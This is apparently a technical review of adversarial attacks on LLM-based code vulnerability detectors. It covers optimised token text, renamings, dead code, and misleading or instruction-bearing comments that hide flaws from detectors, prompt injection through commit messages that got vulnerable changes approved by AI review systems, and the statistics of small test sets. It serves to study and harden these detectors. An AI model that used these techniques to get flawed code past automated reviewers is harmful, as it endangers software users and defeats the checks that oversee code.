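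A white-box attacker can save many wasted trials by calculating a gradient, an estimate of how much each change to the text would move the answer. Sun and colleagues used it to look for a single piece of text $\sigma$ that hides flaws in many different functions. If $T(x_i,\sigma)$ is function $x_i$ with that text inserted, the search tries to maximise

$$J(\sigma)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\log p(\text{benign}\mid T(x_i,\sigma))-\log p(\text{vulnerable}\mid T(x_i,\sigma))\Big]$$

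The bracket is the log-odds of "benign" over "vulnerable". If the model gives "benign" 20% and "vulnerable" 80%, the log-odds are $\log(0.2/0.8)=-1.39$. They are zero when the probabilities are equal and positive when "benign" is more likely. Sun and colleagues averaged over $m=10$ functions, then tested the finished text on the rest.

The average can be high even when few flaws are hidden. If the log-odds for three functions are 6, −1 and −1, the average is 1.3, but the detector flags two of the three.

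Text changes in whole tokens, so the search can't follow the gradient in small steps as it could with a number. The method that Sun and colleagues adapted, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements for each token. It then runs the model on 256 candidate texts, keeps the best and repeats the process up to 500 times. With ten functions, that comes to up to about 1.3 million trials, each testing one candidate on one function.

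Without restrictions, this method would produce text that breaks the program. Sun and colleagues therefore allowed the text only in places that can't affect what the program does: comments, code that never runs, two kinds of compiler instruction, and existing identifiers. They also restricted the characters for each place, so that the text couldn't end a comment early or form an illegal name. New names couldn't clash with names already in use.

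### Results for six detectors

Sun and colleagues took 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions from three public datasets, after removing duplicates. They optimised one text for each of the five edit types on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, then used those texts unchanged against six other models. For each detector, the table gives the percentage of the flaws it had found that each edit type hid. Complete resistance is the percentage that none of the five hid.

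| Detector | Renaming | Comment | Disabled section | Unused macro | Dead code | Complete resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 | 64.5 | 99.0 | 96.3 | 59.8 | 0.3 |
| CodeAstra (7B) | 4.7 | 78.6 | 42.6 | 75.5 | 72.1 | 5.0 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 1.3 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 86.8 | 1.6 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26.9 | 91.5 | 98.8 | 85.8 | 63.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 31.1 | 65.5 | 71.6 | 42.4 | 19.1 | 13.0 |
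| GPT-5-mini | 10.6 | 18.3 | 28.1 | 21.6 | 17.6 | 56.0 |

After the attack, five of the six detectors found at most 13% of the flaws they had found before it. The first three are small models, and the text used to attack them was prepared on a model from a different family.

Complete resistance depends heavily on which attacks a study includes, as StarCoder2-15B's results show. The four edits other than the unused macro together hid at most 7.1% of the flaws the model had found. Without the macro edit, its complete resistance would have been at least 92.9%, and it would have looked like the most robust detector by far.

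GPT-5-mini did best, at 56%. However, Sun and colleagues could attack it only with edits prepared on another model, so 56% is an upper limit on its resistance to these five edit types. Preparing the renaming attack on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model instead raised its success against GPT-5-mini only from 10.6% to 13.4%. This is some evidence that GPT-5-mini is harder to mislead, but its 54% false-positive rate in the clean run may also have helped.

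Optimisation made a large difference. Random text in a comment hid 13.2% of the flaws already found, compared with 91.5% for optimised text of the same length. Random renaming hid 7% to 30%, depending on the model. But part of the gap in the comment test may come from the number of attempts. The optimised text was the best result of a very long search, and Sun and colleagues don't report trying a similar number of random texts. A fairer comparison would use the best of many random texts.

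The optimised text also worked with a prompt that the search had never used. When Sun and colleagues switched to a short question, two of the edit types hid over 97% of the flaws the model otherwise found. They don't name the model or report what share of flaws it found in unedited code with the new prompt, so the result is hard to generalise. Still, it suggests that keeping the prompt secret is weak protection.

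### Why transfer sometimes beats direct optimisation

As expected, renaming worked better as an attack when it was optimised on the target model than when it was prepared on another model. Against Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, renaming prepared on models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters hid 6% to 7% of the flaws the target had found. This rose to 27% when the renaming was prepared on the 14-billion-parameter model, and to 93% when it was optimised on the target itself. A team that tested only attacks prepared on other models would have badly underestimated the risk.

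Sun and colleagues also optimised all five edit types directly on the three smaller models. Each cell shows the success rate by transfer, then by direct optimisation.

| Edit type | Llama 3.1 8B | CodeAstra | StarCoder2-15B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 34.7 → 43.5 | 4.7 → 85.4 | 1.3 → 16.3 |
| Comment | 64.5 → 42.0 | 78.6 → 63.1 | 4.0 → 69.6 |
| Disabled section | 99.0 → 99.0 | 42.6 → 16.6 | 0.2 → 5.5 |
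| Unused macro | 96.3 → 65.5 | 75.5 → 98.9 | 86.8 → 85.3 |
| Dead code | 59.8 → 86.7 | 72.1 → 97.5 | 1.6 → 32.9 |
| Complete resistance | 0.3 → 0.1 | 5.0 → 0.1 | 12.3 → 9.6 |

Direct optimisation did better than transfer in nine of the 15 comparisons and worse in five, with one tie. Of the 3,454 flaws that CodeAstra found in the clean run, it missed all but four in at least one of the five directly optimised attacks.

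Transferring a text from another model can work better than searching directly, because the search improves one text step by step and can get stuck where no small change helps, even though a very different text would work much better. The transferred text may happen to be that text.

In Sun and colleagues' test on the 14-billion-parameter model, the error that the search was trying to reduce fell steadily from 2.89 to about 1.3 for renaming. For comments, it rose to 7.12 as the search added functions, then dropped to about 4.6 and stayed there for the remaining 400 steps. Sun and colleagues suggest that the strict rules for names keep the search steady, while the greater freedom in comments lets the ten functions push the text toward conflicting changes.

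This explains why a direct search can fail, but not why transferred text succeeds. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the comment search got stuck and the renaming search went smoothly, yet comments transferred much better than names to all six detectors. Sun and colleagues also attribute the transferred text's success to learning from several models, but they describe preparing it on only one. It is still uncertain why some text transfers so well.

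A team should run both attacks and count a flaw as hidden if either one works. It can also start a direct search from the transferred text, which may already be effective.

### Limits of the study

Most of the figures come from a single run of the search. Sun and colleagues repeated only the direct renaming attack, using three different sets of ten functions. The attack's success rate averaged 80.7% on CodeAstra, 31.1% on Llama 3.1 8B and 17.6% on StarCoder2, with standard deviations of 7 to 11 points. The table's 43.5% for Llama therefore came from an unusually successful run, and the average is slightly below the 34.7% that transfer achieved. Some of the smaller differences between transfer and direct optimisation may be due to chance.

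Each main result also uses only one placement for each edit type. Moving the comment changed its success rate on Llama from 23% to 75%, so a test should try several placements.

The study doesn't prove that the edited programs behave identically to the originals. Nearly all the edited functions still parsed. In a subset of 1,434 functions, every edited version compiled for four of the edit types, but only 90.9% compiled after renaming. Sun and colleagues counted the compilation failures as unsuccessful attacks. Some faulty renamings may still have passed, because their appendix describes renaming as a plain text replacement, which could change the `len` inside `strlen`, and the compiler check ignored calls to undeclared functions.

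The unnatural names mentioned earlier are another limit. These problems don't undermine the main finding for the four open-weight detectors, because at least one edit type other than renaming hid more than 85% of the flaws each detector had originally found.

### Choosing and reporting a search budget

If an attacker can only submit code to the live gate, the query budget is the number of submissions the gate allows. If the attacker can test edits on a copy, there is no natural limit, so the team should keep raising the budget until extra queries hide few additional flaws. Let $A(q)$ be the share of found flaws that the search hides with a valid edit within $q$ queries per function, which never falls as $q$ grows.

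Suppose the detector found 70 flaws in the clean run, as in the earlier worked example, and the team runs a guided search alongside a control that tries random valid edits.

| Queries per function, at most | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws hidden by guided search | 9 | 18 | 31 | 40 | 42 |
| Flaws hidden by random edits | 8 | 13 | 19 | 24 | 26 |

A workable rule is to stop when roughly tripling the query budget hides at most another 3% of the flaws the model had found. Here, going from 300 to 1,000 queries hides two more of the 70 flaws, so the team can stop. If it had stopped at 30 queries, it would have reported 26% of the flaws as hidden instead of 60%. The control shows that trying edits at random accounts for a good part of the result.

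A flat curve may mean only that this search has reached its limit, which is another reason to run a second kind. Duan and colleagues found that Strike levelled off on a different task, recognising when two pieces of code do the same job. Larger settings barely improved its success rate but sometimes took two to four times as many queries.

Attacks can need very different numbers of queries to succeed. *ALIBI* (2026) describes an attack that rewrites misleading comments in response to the detector's answers. On all four detectors tested, the attack succeeded in over half of cases with about ten queries and in around 90% or more with 30. Strike needed an average of 1,409 queries against CodeGPT. When Duan and colleagues gave Strike a different language model to propose edits, the average fell to 332, but the success rate also fell, from 98.8% to 91.5%. An average number of queries is therefore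 hard to interpret without the success rate.

In the worked example, the guided search makes at most 34,360 queries, and may make fewer because it stops searching on a function once it succeeds. The maximum takes about an hour at 9.8 decisions a second, but four days if the detector reasons for ten seconds before each answer. A team with a slow detector can run the search on a random sample of the flaws it found and report the sample's size.

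A long search can also succeed by chance. If a detector flags a function in 99% of runs regardless of the edit, 300 queries have a 95% chance of producing at least one miss. The team should rerun each successful edit several times, report how often it still works, and classify one-off misses as results of repeated submission.

For a gradient search, the record should give the number of steps, the candidates tried at each step, the random seeds and the functions used for optimisation. The team must leave those functions out of the success rate. If time scales with model size, the 20 hours for one edit type on the 32-billion-parameter model would fall to between four and five hours on a 7-billion-parameter model, and five edit types with three seeds each would take just under three days. Software that runs compressed models often can't calculate gradients, but the team can optimise on the uncompressed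 version, test the result on the compressed file, and continue the search there with queries.

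## Misleading comments and very long files

The optimised comments that Sun and colleagues used mean nothing to a person, but an attacker can also write false comments in plain English. Experiments with this approach in 2026 had mixed results. In one, prewritten comments had no significant effect on eight models. In another, researchers revised their text after each rejection and got 28 of 29 vulnerable changes past tools that had originally rejected them.

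### Why a comment can change the answer

A C compiler removes comments before it translates the program, but a language model receives comments and code as one sequence of tokens. Any token can raise or lower the probability that the model answers "vulnerable". Comments often help the model, because most are true when the author isn't trying to mislead, and some contain facts that are missing from the function.

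If a comment above `set_name` correctly states that every caller limits the name to 15 characters, "benign" is the right label. A detector that receives only this function cannot check the comment, so its answer depends on how strongly the comment influences it. A detector that also receives the callers could check, but the extra code can lower its accuracy. In the tests for *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, adding callers or callees lowered the accuracy of GPT models on C code by up to 25%, although the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash stayed steady.

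Text outside the code has a similar influence. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, five of them open-weight, the same 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and their patched versions, changing only the sentences around the code. When the prompt described the code as marked "vulnerable" rather than "safe" by an automated analysis, Llama 3.3 flagged 41 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions and 45 points more of the patched ones. Recall and the false-positive rate rose or fell together in most of the tests, so the added text mainly shifted the threshold for flagging code.

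The direction of the shift is hard to predict. Mistral Small 3 flagged 9 points fewer vulnerable functions after the "vulnerable" verdict than after the "safe" one. With milder wording about whether the code had passed its pre-merge checks, it flagged 22 points more after a reported failure than after a reported pass. A test with only one wording could therefore give a badly misleading result.

A model can also miss different flaws while its recall stays nearly the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall barely changed when the prompt attributed the code to a senior security engineer instead of a new junior developer. But the model missed 12 flaws only when the code was attributed to the senior engineer, and 15 others only when it was attributed to the junior developer. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

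### Claims, instructions and imitation answers

A false claim about the code, such as the assurance about `set_name`'s callers, gives the detector wrong information and could also fool a human reviewer.

An attacker can write a comment that instructs the model to change its task, for example by asking it not to report a problem. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in the material the model analyses, and the model may follow them as if they came from the operator. A human reviewer would probably notice such a comment and wonder why it was there.

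Injected text can imitate the format of the detector's verdict. The model might copy this text, or the program that reads the answer might pick it up instead of the model's own conclusion. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), a study of phishing detectors, points out that injected text can corrupt the output even when the model's judgement is right. Sun and colleagues treat prompt injection as a test of the software that handles the output format, separate from their tests of how well a model understands code.

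A team should test these separately, because resistance to one is weak evidence of resistance to another. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) observes that current defences look for instructions, so a false claim that contains no instruction can get past them. The team should also save the model's raw answers. If the raw answer is "vulnerable" but the recorded label is "benign", the fault is in the program that reads the answers, which the team can fix without changing the model.

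### Prewritten comments on short programs

For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 vulnerable code samples (50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java), typically 15 to 60 lines long. Each sample came in several versions with identical code. One version had no comments, and others had accurate, neutral, subtly misleading or openly adversarial ones. The adversarial comments combined invented security approvals with requests not to report the flaw, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a false claim from that of an instruction.

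The table compares the adversarial version with the uncommented one. The last column is calculated from the other counts.

| Model | Samples | Found without comments | Lost with adversarial comments | Newly found | Found flaws lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 95 | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 | 3 | 2 | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 91 | 4 | 4 | 4% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 100 | 89 | 1 | 5 | 1% |
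| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 75 | 72 | 5 | 2 | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 72 | 12 | 11 | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100 | 70 | 10 | 12 | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 100 | 53 | 12 | 17 | 23% |

Detection rose or fell by no more than about 5 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant, though a small effect is easy to miss with 100 samples. Thornton concludes that the open-weight models, which found far fewer flaws to begin with, resist adversarial comments as well as the commercial models do.

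The last column makes that conclusion less certain. The open-weight models missed 14% to 23% of the flaws they had found without the comments, and their totals stayed level only because they found others they had missed before. Thornton ran each version once, at a temperature of 0.3, so we don't know how many answers would have changed if the uncommented code had been run again. If most of the losses are random, the comments did little harm, but the models are unreliable. Thornton argues that frontier models barely vary at this temperature. If that were also true of the open-weight models, the comments must have caused most of the losses and gains.

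The samples were easy for the commercial models, which found 89% to 96% of the flaws in uncommented code. Even accurate comments, which included explicit warnings about the vulnerability, raised detection by at most 3 points. Thornton also tried three more elaborate kinds of adversarial comment on the first 30 samples. Detection was higher in this test, mostly because those samples were easier and included no Java. The open-weight models were tested only on the uncommented and adversarial versions, so the study doesn't show how neutral or subtly misleading comments affect them. Thornton also didn't measure false alarms.

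### Text revised against the reviewer

In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) report two experiments on framing, the way a description of code influences judgements about it. In the first, they gave six models 247 vulnerable files and 250 patched ones and changed only the prompt. One prompt was neutral, and the most reassuring one asserted that the code was free of a specific type of vulnerability. Each cell in the table shows the result for the neutral prompt, then for the most reassuring one.

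| Model | Vulnerable files flagged (%) | Patched files flagged (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2 → 3.6 | 96.8 → 2.0 | 0.4 → 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4 → 8.5 | 68.4 → 5.2 | 0.0 → 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8 → 53.8 | 95.2 → 49.2 | 1.6 → 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5 → 79.4 | 92.8 → 66.4 | 2.7 → 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4 → 75.5 | 95.7 → 54.9 | 1.7 → 20.6 |
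| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7 → 88.8 | 88.0 → 71.2 | 7.7 → 17.6 |

GPT-4o-mini's recall collapsed, but with the neutral prompt it had also flagged nearly every patched file, so it had barely been distinguishing vulnerable files from patched ones. For every model except Opus 4.5, most alarms on vulnerable files under the neutral prompt were about something other than the actual vulnerability.

Surprisingly, all six models were better at distinguishing vulnerable files from patched ones when given the false reassurance, and Sonnet 4.5 improved by a wide margin. The reassuring prompt named a vulnerability type, which may have shown the models where to look. The false-positive rates are also overstated, because about a quarter of the 240 alarms the researchers checked on patched files were for other, real bugs.

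An attacker usually can't edit the detector's prompt, so the second experiment used text that a contributor controls: the description of a proposed change, its commit message and the comments in the code. The researchers undid the fixes for 33 known vulnerabilities in 20 open-source projects and submitted these changes to isolated copies of two review systems, one built on Claude Code and the other on CodeRabbit. With a plain description, the systems rejected 29 of the 33 changes.

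Prewritten claims of authority or correctness did little to get changes approved. The researchers tried every combination of three types of claim on each change, for a total of 264 tests. One rejection became an approval, but the system rejected that change in all five reruns. In another case, a misleading claim caused the reviewer to reject a change it had approved with the plain description.

Text written for the particular change was far more effective. The first attempt got 15 of the 33 changes approved, and up to ten rounds of revision raised the total to 32, including 28 of the 29 that the systems had rejected with a plain description. The approvals recurred in 76% of reruns with Claude Code and 66% with CodeRabbit. The one change that was never approved called `eval()`, which runs text as code, and CodeRabbit flagged the call every time.

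The descriptions of the changes also affected the results. When the researchers deleted only the description, Claude Code went back to rejecting 12 of 17 changes, but CodeRabbit rejected only 4 of 15, so commit messages and comments probably mattered more for CodeRabbit. In one case, CodeRabbit searched the code for a protective function and found its name in a comment. The comment misled the search tool as well as the model, so a team whose detector uses search tools should test those tools too.

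In *ALIBI*, adaptive comments alone defeated four detectors in over 90% of cases, and two of the four were the small open-weight models OpenVul and VulnLLM-R.

### Scattered comments and huge scripts

In March 2026 Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on its network, found a script containing thousands of lines of notices addressed to AI reviewers in several languages. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes the experiment that followed. The company's researchers took 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive, scattered different numbers of false safety notices through them, and asked seven unnamed models to judge the scripts. The full experiment took 18,400 model calls.

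On average, the models detected 67.3% of the scripts without added comments. Detection fell to 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of a file and rose to 99% when they made up more than 25%. According to Cloudflare, a few comments make the model more likely to judge a script benign, while a large number look suspicious.

File size offers another explanation. Twenty comments of 100 bytes each make up about 17% of a 10 KB script but less than 0.1% of a 3 MB one, so the "under 1%" group must contain a disproportionate number of large files. With or without added comments, the models detected nearly all the scripts under 500 KB but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 MB. In one comparison of scripts of similar size, adding 20 comments raised detection by 4.9 points.

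The result for one of the cheaper models is a better sign that the comments had an effect. Its detection rate fell from 90% to 67% with as few as 20 comments, then moved back towards its original level with 1,000 or more. Another model flagged more of the scripts, reaching 91% at 1,000 comments. The language also mattered, as notices in Russian raised one model's detection rate by 14 points.

The models had to judge what each script was for rather than find an accidental flaw, and a notice can mislead a model about a script's purpose more easily than about a missing length check. All 100 scripts were malicious or abusive, so the 99% rate doesn't show whether the models would also flag a harmless script full of such notices. Cloudflare also left malformed answers out of the comment-density figures, and some of the frontier models stopped following the required format at 1,000 comments. A gate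 that doesn't block unreadable answers could let that code through.

### Why long files hide flaws

A program that cuts a long file to fit a model's input limit may remove the part that contains the flaw. Cloudflare shortened 47 scripts to meet such limits. Its researchers report that models also missed malicious code within the limit when thousands of lines of ordinary library code surrounded it.

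*LongGuard* (2026) separates these effects in a different kind of detector, models that screen text for unsafe content. When harmless text filled the extra space, recall fell from 76% on very short inputs to 25% at 32,000 tokens. When repeated unsafe text filled it instead, recall fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, the shrinking share of the input that was unsafe. Four of the models also gave unreadable answers to between 6.5% and 39.7% of the longest inputs.

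A flaw's position in a file can also affect whether a model finds it. In *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025) moved 15 web vulnerabilities to different places in files of 4,000 to 25,000 characters, padded with other code from the same projects. Six models, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, found fewer flaws in longer files, and fewer still near the end of those files. Splitting real files into smaller pieces raised recall by more than a third on average but also produced more false alarms, because most of the pieces contained no flaw.

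Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may not have the same weakness. Still, 25,000 characters is an ordinary length for a source file, and the 4,096-token limit that Sun and colleagues used is about 16,000 characters, at roughly four characters per token. A small local model may therefore have trouble with files much smaller than 3 MB.

### Why the results disagree

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) also contrasts Thornton's result with studies that found large effects. The difference between fixed and adaptive text explains much of the conflict. Alexopoulos and colleagues tried both on the same tools and vulnerabilities. Their fixed claims had almost no effect, like Thornton's, but their revised text nearly always worked. Thornton acknowledges that a real attacker could keep revising comments against a particular model.

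Alexopoulos and colleagues report that revising in response to feedback succeeded far more often than resubmitting a rejected change or writing new text without feedback, even with the same number of reviews. Repetition alone may help more against a small model whose answers vary. A team can test this by submitting unchanged code as many times as it submits code with revised comments.

Newer models seem harder to sway with a single fixed sentence. The most reassuring prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's recall by 94 points and Opus 4.5's by 7. But the review systems that approved 32 of the 33 changes used Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, so a newer model offers little protection against revised text. Older or weaker models don't always fail, either. Fixed comments barely changed the total number of flaws that Thornton's three open-weight models found.

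The tasks also differed. Each of Thornton's samples was short and had one flaw that a conventional code scanner could detect. In the review experiment, the model often had to judge whether removing a safeguard was dangerous, and a good argument can sway that judgement. False claims plausibly do more damage when the code is more ambiguous or longer, but this is still a guess because none of these studies varied the difficulty of the flaw alone.

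Thornton's scoring may have hidden part of any effect the misleading comments had. An answer counted as a detection if it contained a keyword for that type of vulnerability, so a model that repeated a comment's false claim that there was "no SQL injection" could get credit for finding one. Thornton argues that any bias cancels out because the same keywords were used to score the code with and without comments, but the uncommented code had no false claim to repeat. A check of 14 answers to the elaborate comments found one that repeated the claim. That suggests the problem is small, but the check covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek Chat, so it isn't much evidence about the open-weight models.

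Thornton's result is therefore reasonable evidence that a careless attacker using a stock comment will usually fail, but poor evidence about an attacker who can download the detector's model and revise the comment in private.

### Comments and file lengths to test

The basic test keeps the code identical and changes only the comment. For `set_name`, the versions might be:

| Version | Comment | Correct label |
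|---|---|---|
| No comment | None | Vulnerable |
| Accurate | A warning that the function doesn't check the length | Vulnerable |
| Neutral | A description of what the function is for | Vulnerable |
| Misleading | A false assurance that all callers limit the length | Vulnerable |
| True assurance | The same assurance, in a program where it is true | Benign |

The neutral version is the control for the misleading one, because adding any comment makes the input longer and may change the answer. If a detector finds 70 flaws without comments, then loses 6 of them with neutral comments and 25 with misleading ones, the false content accounts for roughly 19. The team also needs to test the true assurance, because a detector that ignored every comment would pass the misleading test perfectly but might raise a false alarm when the assurance is true. The team should supply the callers whenever the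 deployed detector would see them, so that the detector has a fair chance of checking the assurance.

The patched twin should get the same comments, plus a false warning that its length check doesn't work, to test whether comments can cause false alarms. Comments that give instructions and comments that imitate an answer should go in separate versions, with separate results. The team can start with several fixed wordings of each, then revise them based on how its own detector responds, and report the fixed and adaptive results side by side.

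The team should choose file lengths by measuring the files that the detector will receive. A sensible minimum would be a typical length, a length that only one file in twenty exceeds, and the longest length that the system accepts. The team should pad the files with real code from the same project and place the flaw near the start, in the middle and near the end in separate runs. Testing both the vulnerable and patched versions makes 18 runs per flaw, or 360 for a sample of 20 flaws. The log should record whether the flawed lines reached the model, because a better model won't help if the program cuts them off first.

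Finally, the team should repeat the neutral and misleading versions at the typical and longest file lengths. Comparing the two versions at each length avoids mixing the effect of comments with the effect of file size, a problem in Cloudflare's density figures because files with a low share of comments were often very large.

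## What a small curated test set can show

A team can check a hundred or two hundred functions by hand, while the largest public datasets contain hundreds of thousands. The small set is often better for an attack test because its labels are more reliable. But rates measured on it are imprecise, and it can have faults that adding more functions wouldn't fix.

### The case for a small set

Large datasets are usually labelled by scripts that find commits that fixed a vulnerability and mark every function those commits changed as vulnerable, even though some of the changes may be unrelated to the flaw. For *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) had three people check 50 functions labelled vulnerable from each of several datasets. In Devign, which was labelled this way, only 24% of the checked functions were vulnerable. In SVEN, a set of about 1,600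 functions that its creators labelled by hand, 94% were.

A small set also makes it practical to write an input that triggers each flaw and run that input after every edit. Large datasets rarely allow this. Of the eleven vulnerability datasets that *SoK* compares, only the synthetic dataset SARD comes with a full set of executable tests.

The team can make several matched versions of each function, so that differences in difficulty between functions aren't mistaken for the effect of an attack. It can choose code that the model probably hasn't seen in training, such as recent fixes or its own private code. Testing is also quick, since running 200 functions in 20 versions each takes about 11 hours if the detector needs ten seconds per answer.

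### How uncertain a single rate is

Suppose a detector finds 70 of 100 flaws. With a different 100 flaws of the same kind, it might have found 64 or 75. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ items, Wilson's version of the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

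Most of the results below come from the earlier worked example.

| Result | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found in the clean run, 70 of 100 | 70% | 60–78% |
| Found flaws hidden by the first attack, 28 of 70 | 40% | 29–52% |
| Complete resistance, 24 of 70 | 34% | 24–46% |
| Flaws of one weakness type found, 14 of 20 | 70% | 48–85% |
| Flaws of a rare type found, 2 of 4 | 50% | 15–85% |

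The attack rates are less certain than recall because they are calculated from only the flaws the detector found. This is a serious problem for weak detectors. A detector that finds 26 of 100 flaws, about OpenVul's rate, leaves only 26 for the attack test. If an attack hides 13 of them, the attack rate is 50%, with an interval from 32% to 68%.

A result of zero failures also leaves the true failure rate uncertain. If that rate is $r$, the chance of no failures in 30 trials is $(1-r)^{30}$. This chance falls to 5% when $r$ is 9.5%, so zero failures in 30 trials is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. For $n$ trials, this upper limit is approximately $3/n$. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 found all 30 flaws when Thornton added comments with detailed but invented security sign-offs. That result rules out a miss rate of 30% on similar code, but it doesn't rule out a rate of 8%.

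A small set is much better at proving weakness than robustness. If an attack hides all ten flaws in a set, the same reasoning puts the attack's true success rate at 74% or more. Even one hidden flaw proves that the attack can work, if the edit is valid and the result recurs on a rerun.

### Comparing the same functions before and after

An attack test runs the detector twice on the same functions, so the comparison should use each function's two results together. A discordant pair is a function on which the detector is right in one run and wrong in the other. Let $b$ be the number of flaws lost under the attack and $c$ the number newly found. McNemar's exact test asks how often a split at least this uneven would occur if losses and gains were equally likely:

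$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

(If the formula gives more than 1, $p$ is 1.) The formula excludes functions with the same result in both runs, because they give no information about the direction of the change.

With 8 losses and 3 gains in 100 vulnerable functions, $p$ is 0.23. A split this uneven would happen by chance in almost a quarter of such tests, so the result is inconclusive. With the same rates in 1,000 functions, there are 80 losses and 30 gains, and $p$ is below 0.00001. An interval for the drop in recall is more informative than $p$ alone:

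$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Recall falls by 5 points in both tests. The interval runs from a 1-point gain to an 11-point drop in the small test, and from a 3-point to a 7-point drop in the large one.

F1 isn't a simple share of the items, so it needs a different method, usually a paired bootstrap. From a test set of 100 vulnerable functions and their patched versions, a program draws 100 pairs at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates F1 for the drawn functions twice, once with the clean labels and once with the labels after the attack, and subtracts one score from the other. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

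In the worked example, F1 fell by 0.218, with a paired interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.29. If the two runs had used different functions, the interval would have been about 0.10 to 0.33. The bootstrap doesn't work for a result with no failures, because every resample would also contain none. The interval would have no width, and the detector would look perfect.

*REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) illustrates why the program should draw whole pairs. Its detector reads a language model's internal activations instead of its written answer. On 435 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, it labelled 60.0% of the functions correctly, with an interval of 57.8% to 62.2%. Treating the 870 functions as unrelated would have widened the margin from 2.2 points to 3.3. The margin is narrower with whole pairs because the detector gave both functions the same label in three-quarters of the pairs, and one of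 those two labels is always right, so each of those pairs scores exactly 50%.

The detector's accuracy was 0.8 points higher than that of VulTriage, a slower rival. The interval for this difference ran from −2.1 to +3.8 points, so 435 pairs were too few to show which detector was more accurate. A team with 100 pairs would probably not be able to separate two detectors this close.

### How many functions a test needs

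The number of functions required depends on the size of the drop and on how many answers change in either direction. Let $\delta$ be the drop in recall that the team wants to detect and $\psi$ the share of discordant pairs. For an 80% chance of getting $p$ below 0.05, the number of vulnerable functions needed is about

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

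| Discordant pairs | 5-point drop | 10-point drop | 15-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 75 | – |
| 23% | 720 | 180 | 80 |
| 35% | 1,100 | 270 | 120 |

One cell is blank because recall can't fall by 15 points if only 10% of answers change. The exact test needs slightly more functions than the table gives.

Random changes in a detector's answers therefore make a test much less sensitive. If fixing the temperature at zero reduces discordant pairs from 23% to 10%, the team needs 310 functions instead of 720 to detect a 5-point drop. Changing that setting takes far less work than finding and checking another 410 vulnerable functions.

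### Thornton's null result

In Thornton's test of adversarial comments, Llama 3.3 70B lost 12 detections and gained 11 across 100 samples, a 1-point drop in recall. The interval runs from an 8-point gain to a 10-point drop. Thornton considers a 5-point drop large enough to matter in practice, so the result does not rule out a meaningful loss of recall.

With 23 changed answers, a loss would have been statistically significant only if at least 17 had changed for the worse and at most 6 for the better, a net drop of at least 11 points. If the comments had really lowered Llama's recall by 5 points, a test of 100 samples would have had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting the drop.

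The paper's calculation is more optimistic because it assumes almost no gains. A 10-point drop made up of 10 losses and no gains gives a $p$ of 0.002, and a 5-point drop made up of 5 losses and no gains gives 0.063. Thornton bases these cases on the commercial models, which missed only 5% to 11% of the flaws in uncommented code and so had few left to gain. The open-weight models missed 28% to 47%.

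Even for the commercial models, the calculation overstates the chance of detecting a small effect. It treats the number of losses as fixed, but a true loss rate of 5% would produce fewer than five losses in 44% of tests. The chance of detecting the effect at Thornton's looser threshold of 0.10 is therefore about 56%, not the 80% given in the paper. At the usual threshold of 0.05, it is 38%.

Combining the results from the three open-weight models gives a more precise estimate. Together they had 34 losses and 40 gains in 300 comparisons, a net gain of 2 points with a margin of error of about 5.6 points. This makes an average drop of more than about 4 points unlikely. The true margin may be wider because all three models judged the same samples, but the combined result is still reasonable evidence that these fixed comments had no large average effect.

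However, a null result is weak evidence of safety against an attacker who can test comments on the model first. McNemar's test compares the number of flaws a comment hides with the number it exposes, so a comment that hides 12 flaws and exposes 11 others gives a null result, but the attacker would use it only on the 12. Without a second run of the uncommented code, it is also unclear how many of those 12 the model missed by chance.

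The 30 samples with the more elaborate comments have a different problem, because the commercial models mostly found them easier than the full set.

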